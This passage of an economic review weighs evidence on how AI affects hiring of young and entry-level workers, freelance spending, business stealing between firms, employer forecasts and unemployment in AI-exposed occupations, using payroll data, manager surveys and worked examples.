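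Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the trends in more and less exposed occupations already differed before ChatGPT's release. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed, because office work survived lockdowns better. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the pandemic gain by November 2022, so the remaining 17 or so cannot be a return to the pre-pandemic level. They could still come from another lasting change that began before ChatGPT.

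*What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), suggests that other causes probably explain the first part of the decline, because AI models could do little in 2022. An effect of AI is more plausible from 2024 on, since by then the models were much better and more firms used them.

Remote work could also hurt beginners, because they learn less when they rarely see experienced colleagues. Lambert and Schindler's 2026 study of online professional profiles and job advertisements found that controlling for remote work considerably weakened the link between AI and junior hiring. Controlling for it did not have this effect in the payroll data, where young people's employment also grew more slowly in jobs that are exposed to AI but can't be done from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Remote work is therefore unlikely to explain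 the whole link.

Education is the hardest explanation to dismiss, since controlling for it halves the estimate. School closures may have left recent graduates less well prepared, and exposed occupations employ more graduates. But education may also be how AI affects young people, because AI models are good at the written knowledge that universities teach. The two explanations are hard to separate in the data because graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed group. Among occupations with few graduates, young people's employment still fell in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed, which suggests that education is not the whole explanation.

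### How far the payroll results apply to the whole country

ADP's customers differ from typical American employers. The sample has few firms with under ten employees, so if young people moved from large firms to start-ups, the data would show a drop in their employment.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results against the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 points in the payroll data but 2.2 points in the survey, too small to distinguish from zero. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps were similar, at 23.1 points in the payroll data and 21.3 in the survey. The results differed most in education, health and public administration, where young people's employment grew faster in exposed occupations according to the survey. Changes to the survey's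 population weights explain part of the difference. The decline therefore looks real in the office industries where firms use AI most, but 19% is probably too high for the country as a whole.

Anthropic measured how often young people start new jobs, using the monthly household survey from which the government calculates unemployment. Since ChatGPT's release, 22- to 25-year-olds have started jobs in highly exposed occupations at a 14% lower rate than in 2022. The drop was only just statistically significant, and there was none among older workers. Some of the young people who didn't start these jobs may have stayed in another job or returned to education.

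### Which junior work managers would give to AI

If firms hire fewer beginners because of AI, they may be avoiding inexperienced people or automating the simple tasks that beginners usually do. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) tested these two explanations with managers at 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy, which includes software, media and consulting.

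Each manager imagined that their firm had a lasting need for more capacity in work that entry-level employees normally do. About half the firms, chosen at random, received a questionnaire describing standardised tasks, such as maintaining data or answering recurring enquiries. The others read about tasks that require judgement and knowledge of context, such as preparing recommendations for individual customers. Managers then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to use AI instead of hiring an entry-level employee.

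The average was 3.2 for standardised tasks and about half a point lower for complex ones. The job was entry-level in both versions, so the difference comes from the tasks. A firm therefore has less reason to replace beginners with AI if it gives them work that requires judgement.

Managers also rated the importance of having a person review the AI's output at 4.3 out of 5 for standardised tasks and about 0.15 points higher for complex ones. Demand for supervision is evidently high even for simple work, but the question did not cover how many hours of review managers would pay for or whether they would hire anyone to do it.

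Before reading about the imaginary tasks, the managers had said how they expected AI to affect their actual hiring over two years.

| Expected effect of AI on hiring | Entry-level employees | Experienced employees |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 31.3% | 24.9% |
| No effect | 63% | 65% |
| Increase | 5.5% | 10.1% |

More managers expected hiring to fall than to rise for both groups. Rost and Stephany had predicted that managers would expect to increase hiring of experienced people, who could oversee the AI. The result supports the view that AI shifts work towards experienced staff without adding jobs, although a few firms planning large increases could outweigh many planning small cuts.

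Among firms whose revenue had fallen and whose managers expected it to fall again, 42% expected AI to reduce entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5% of firms with mixed or stable revenue. Struggling firms may have a stronger reason to automate, or their managers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. All these answers are forecasts or responses to a hypothetical case, and Rost and Stephany did not observe whom the firms later hired.

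### Who will supervise agents in ten years

Beginners also learn by doing simple tasks. A junior claims handler who has settled a thousand ordinary claims can recognise an unusual one, a skill that a supervisor of agents needs. If agents settle the ordinary claims and the firm hires fewer juniors, it trains fewer future supervisors. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) describes this problem in software engineering, where AI is reducing entry-level opportunities.

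If a firm hired fewer juniors, the resulting shortage of experienced staff would take years to appear. Suppose an insurer has 40 experienced claims handlers and loses 10% of them, or four, each year. It hires eight juniors a year, and half of them stay the five years it takes to be promoted, which is enough to replace the four who leave. If the insurer then halved junior hiring to four a year and half of them still stayed, promotions would fall to two a year, but only after five years.

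| End of year | Junior hires that year | Promotions that year | Experienced staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 40 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 40 |
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 32 |
| 15 | 8 | 2 | 27 |

For five years the insurer saves money and has as many experienced staff as before, because the juniors it hired earlier are still moving up. By year 10 it has lost a fifth of its experienced staff. We assume in the table that it then returns to hiring eight juniors a year, but the first of these are not ready until year 16, so the number of experienced staff keeps falling.

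An insurer can avoid the shortage by hiring people a competitor has trained. Every insurer therefore has a reason to leave training to others, but hiring from competitors stops working if they all do. De Lima, Johnston and Malin, writing for the data company S&P Global, quote an interviewee at a small American education business who expected lost skills and a large employment gap within a few years, because firms now use AI instead of hiring young people.

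The reduced hiring is a mistake only if the firm will still need those experienced people. If agents improve so much that 27 claims handlers can supervise all the work, the insurer in the example has adjusted early. But it has to decide in year 1, when nobody knows how good agents will be in year 10, and a shortage of experienced handlers takes much longer to correct than a surplus.

Public evidence on what firms have tried in response is thin. Some now expect more from beginners. Rost and Stephany cite research by Westby and colleagues, which found that employers wanted more experience, problem-solving and communication in the junior software jobs they still advertised. That may suit a firm, but applicants then have to gain the experience elsewhere. They also compete with experienced workers, who, with at least ten years' experience, sent 30% of applications for American entry-level jobs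 in May 2026, according to figures from the job site Indeed quoted in *The Capability Transfer* (2026). Advertisements for entry-level jobs had fallen by 7.5% in a year, while those for senior jobs had risen by 14.7%.

Other firms train the staff they already have. De Lima and colleagues report that small firms usually teach AI skills on the job, and a German electrical manufacturer was setting up a team in its purchasing department to introduce AI and train employees. These measures help people who are past the first years of their careers. Firms could help beginners more directly by reserving for them some ordinary cases that an agent could handle more cheaply, and treating the extra cost as training. Rost and Stephany call for new ways for beginners to develop judgement, but did not test any.

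### Freelancers and the three-cent estimate

A firm can cut its spending on freelancers within days, without redundancy pay or any change in headcount. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, looked for such cuts in payments firms made through Ramp, whose data Kharazian and colleagues also used. He followed firms that had bought work through online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in early 2022, and compared their spending there with their payments to OpenAI and Anthropic up to the third quarter of 2025.

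More than half of the firms that used the marketplaces in spring 2022 spent nothing on them three years later. The marketplaces' share of all spending fell from 0.66% at the end of 2021 to 0.14%, while the two AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85%.

To test whether falling freelance spending was related to rising AI spending, Stevens compared firms by how much they had relied on freelancers before ChatGPT, since those that relied on them most had the most to gain from AI. The quarter of firms that had relied on freelancers most later made the largest cuts in freelance spending and the largest increases in AI spending. Their AI spending rose by about three cents for each dollar their freelance spending fell.

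The three-cent figure is not very solid. It applies only to the most reliant quarter of firms, and the figure for the next quarter was 30 cents. Stevens thinks the true rate probably lies between the two. Even for the most reliant firms, he estimates that the share spent on freelancers fell by 15 points while the share spent on AI rose by 0.8 points, which implies about five cents rather than three.

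The remaining 97 cents is not all savings, either. If a firm used to pay a freelancer $500 for a brochure and an employee now makes it with AI in four hours, the firm spends a few cents on AI and perhaps $200 on the employee's time. Stevens could not observe that time, or the cost of engineers and computers for firms that built their own tools.

Some of the fall would have happened without AI. Firms often use freelancers for a single project, so many of those that used one in early 2022 would have stopped by 2025. The firms that relied most on freelancers had also spent unusually heavily on them at the end of 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and may have been returning to normal. But these firms also increased their AI spending more than others did, which suggests that AI replaced part of the work. Stevens says the results do not show that total demand for labour will fall.

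The decline has continued. Moretti reports in *What the jobs report won't show*, an article for Ramp, that 58.5% of the firms that used freelancers in 2022 had stopped entirely by the first quarter of 2026, up eight percentage points from spring 2025.

Demand has risen for freelancers with some skills and fallen for those with others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which demand for freelance writing and translation dropped sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a similar change within the kinds of work exposed to AI, with fewer jobs overall but more complex and better-paid ones remaining. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) reports that AI-related contracts on Upwork involve considerably more hours than others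 at almost the same hourly rate. Growth in one kind of freelance work does little for people who depended on another, since a translator, for example, can rarely take a machine learning contract.

### When one firm's growth is another's loss

When a firm grows by taking customers from competitors, economists call it business stealing. The clearest evidence that automation can cause it comes from industrial robots. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, studied 55,390 French manufacturing firms, of which 598 adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. The adopters were large and accounted for 20% of manufacturing employment.

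MIT News reports that hours worked rose by 10.9% at firms that adopted robots. Across an industry, however, a 20-percentage-point rise in robot use was associated with a 3.2% fall in employment. Robots lowered adopters' costs, which let those firms charge less than their competitors and win customers from them.

A study of only the firms that adopt robots would show job growth even if their industry lost jobs overall. For example, in an industry with 100,000 workers, 20,000 of them at adopting firms, a 10.9% rise in employment at those firms would add about 2,200 jobs. If the industry as a whole lost 3,200 jobs, the other firms must have lost about 5,400, or nearly 7% of their staff.

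Business stealing can also distort comparisons between adopters and other firms. Suppose two firms each have 100 employees, and one adopts AI and takes enough business from the other to move five jobs. The adopter now has 105 employees and its rival 95. A study comparing the two would report that adoption raised employment by about 10%, although the total number of jobs has not changed.

This kind of double counting could affect Kharazian and colleagues' finding that employment grew by 10% at small firms that spent heavily on AI. The effect may be small, because the comparison firms, which adopted AI later, probably included few direct competitors. But the heavy spenders may also have won customers from firms outside the sample, and the data can't show how many customers they won this way.

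The French result may not hold for agents. If lower prices or new products lead customers to buy more in total, an adopter can grow without shrinking its rivals. Adopters may also take less business from competitors as those competitors adopt agents. Nobody has yet published a study of agents that follows both adopters and their competitors.

### What employers report and expect

Surveys of employers include firms that lose business as well as firms that gain it. In the international survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 69% of firms were already using AI, but nine in ten executives had so far seen no effect from it on employment.

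The executives in NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) expected employment to fall by 0.7%, with about two thirds of the cut coming from reduced hiring. At a firm with 1,000 employees, that would mean seven fewer jobs, about five of them because the firm hired fewer people.

The researchers surveyed employees only in the United States, so the employees' expected rise of 0.5% is best compared with the American executives' forecast of a 1.2% cut. This gap is wider than the one between the employees' forecast and the international average for executives. Executives decide how many people to hire, so their forecast is probably a better guide to hiring plans. But they may know less about the work itself, and they use AI for only about an hour and a half a week.

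In S&P Global's 2026 survey of businesses, De Lima and colleagues found that the percentage of firms that added staff over the previous 12 months was 5 points lower worldwide than the percentage that cut staff because of AI. The difference ranged from −6 points in Britain to +9 in Italy. Their earlier report had found a neutral or slightly positive result worldwide.

For the next year, the balance of expectations was −2 points overall. The balance was +3 among small firms, +2 among medium-sized firms and −13 among large firms. Because it counts firms and not jobs, the overall figure may understate the expected job losses. Hiring records show a similar split, with large firms hiring fewer people and some small ones growing.

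### Unemployment in exposed occupations

SIEPR's review finds that since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of American workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. If AI had already put many people out of work, unemployment should have risen fastest in the most exposed occupations. The similar rises look like a weaker labour market for everybody.

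Anthropic reached a similar result in March 2026 with its own measure of exposure to AI, and estimated that its method could detect a difference of about one percentage point. That is sensitive enough to detect the kind of collapse some forecasters predict. If the most exposed tenth of all workers lost their jobs, unemployment in the most exposed quarter would rise from 3% to 43%.

Smaller job losses could go undetected. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations in 2022. Even if AI caused the whole 19% shortfall, that shortfall would equal only about 1% of the sample's employment.

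Many of those affected would also not appear in the unemployment rate for an exposed occupation. The survey classifies unemployed people by their previous job, so a graduate who has never worked as a programmer does not count as an unemployed programmer. Someone who takes a job in a shop counts as employed, as does a freelancer who has lost half her customers. Someone who returns to university is not in the labour force.

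New graduates' unemployment rate avoids the first of these problems because it doesn't depend on a previous occupation. According to SIEPR, it rose 1.6 percentage points in three years, to 5.6% in early 2026. But a September 2026 study by Fairlie and Wu, cited by Rost and Stephany, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates relative to other workers.
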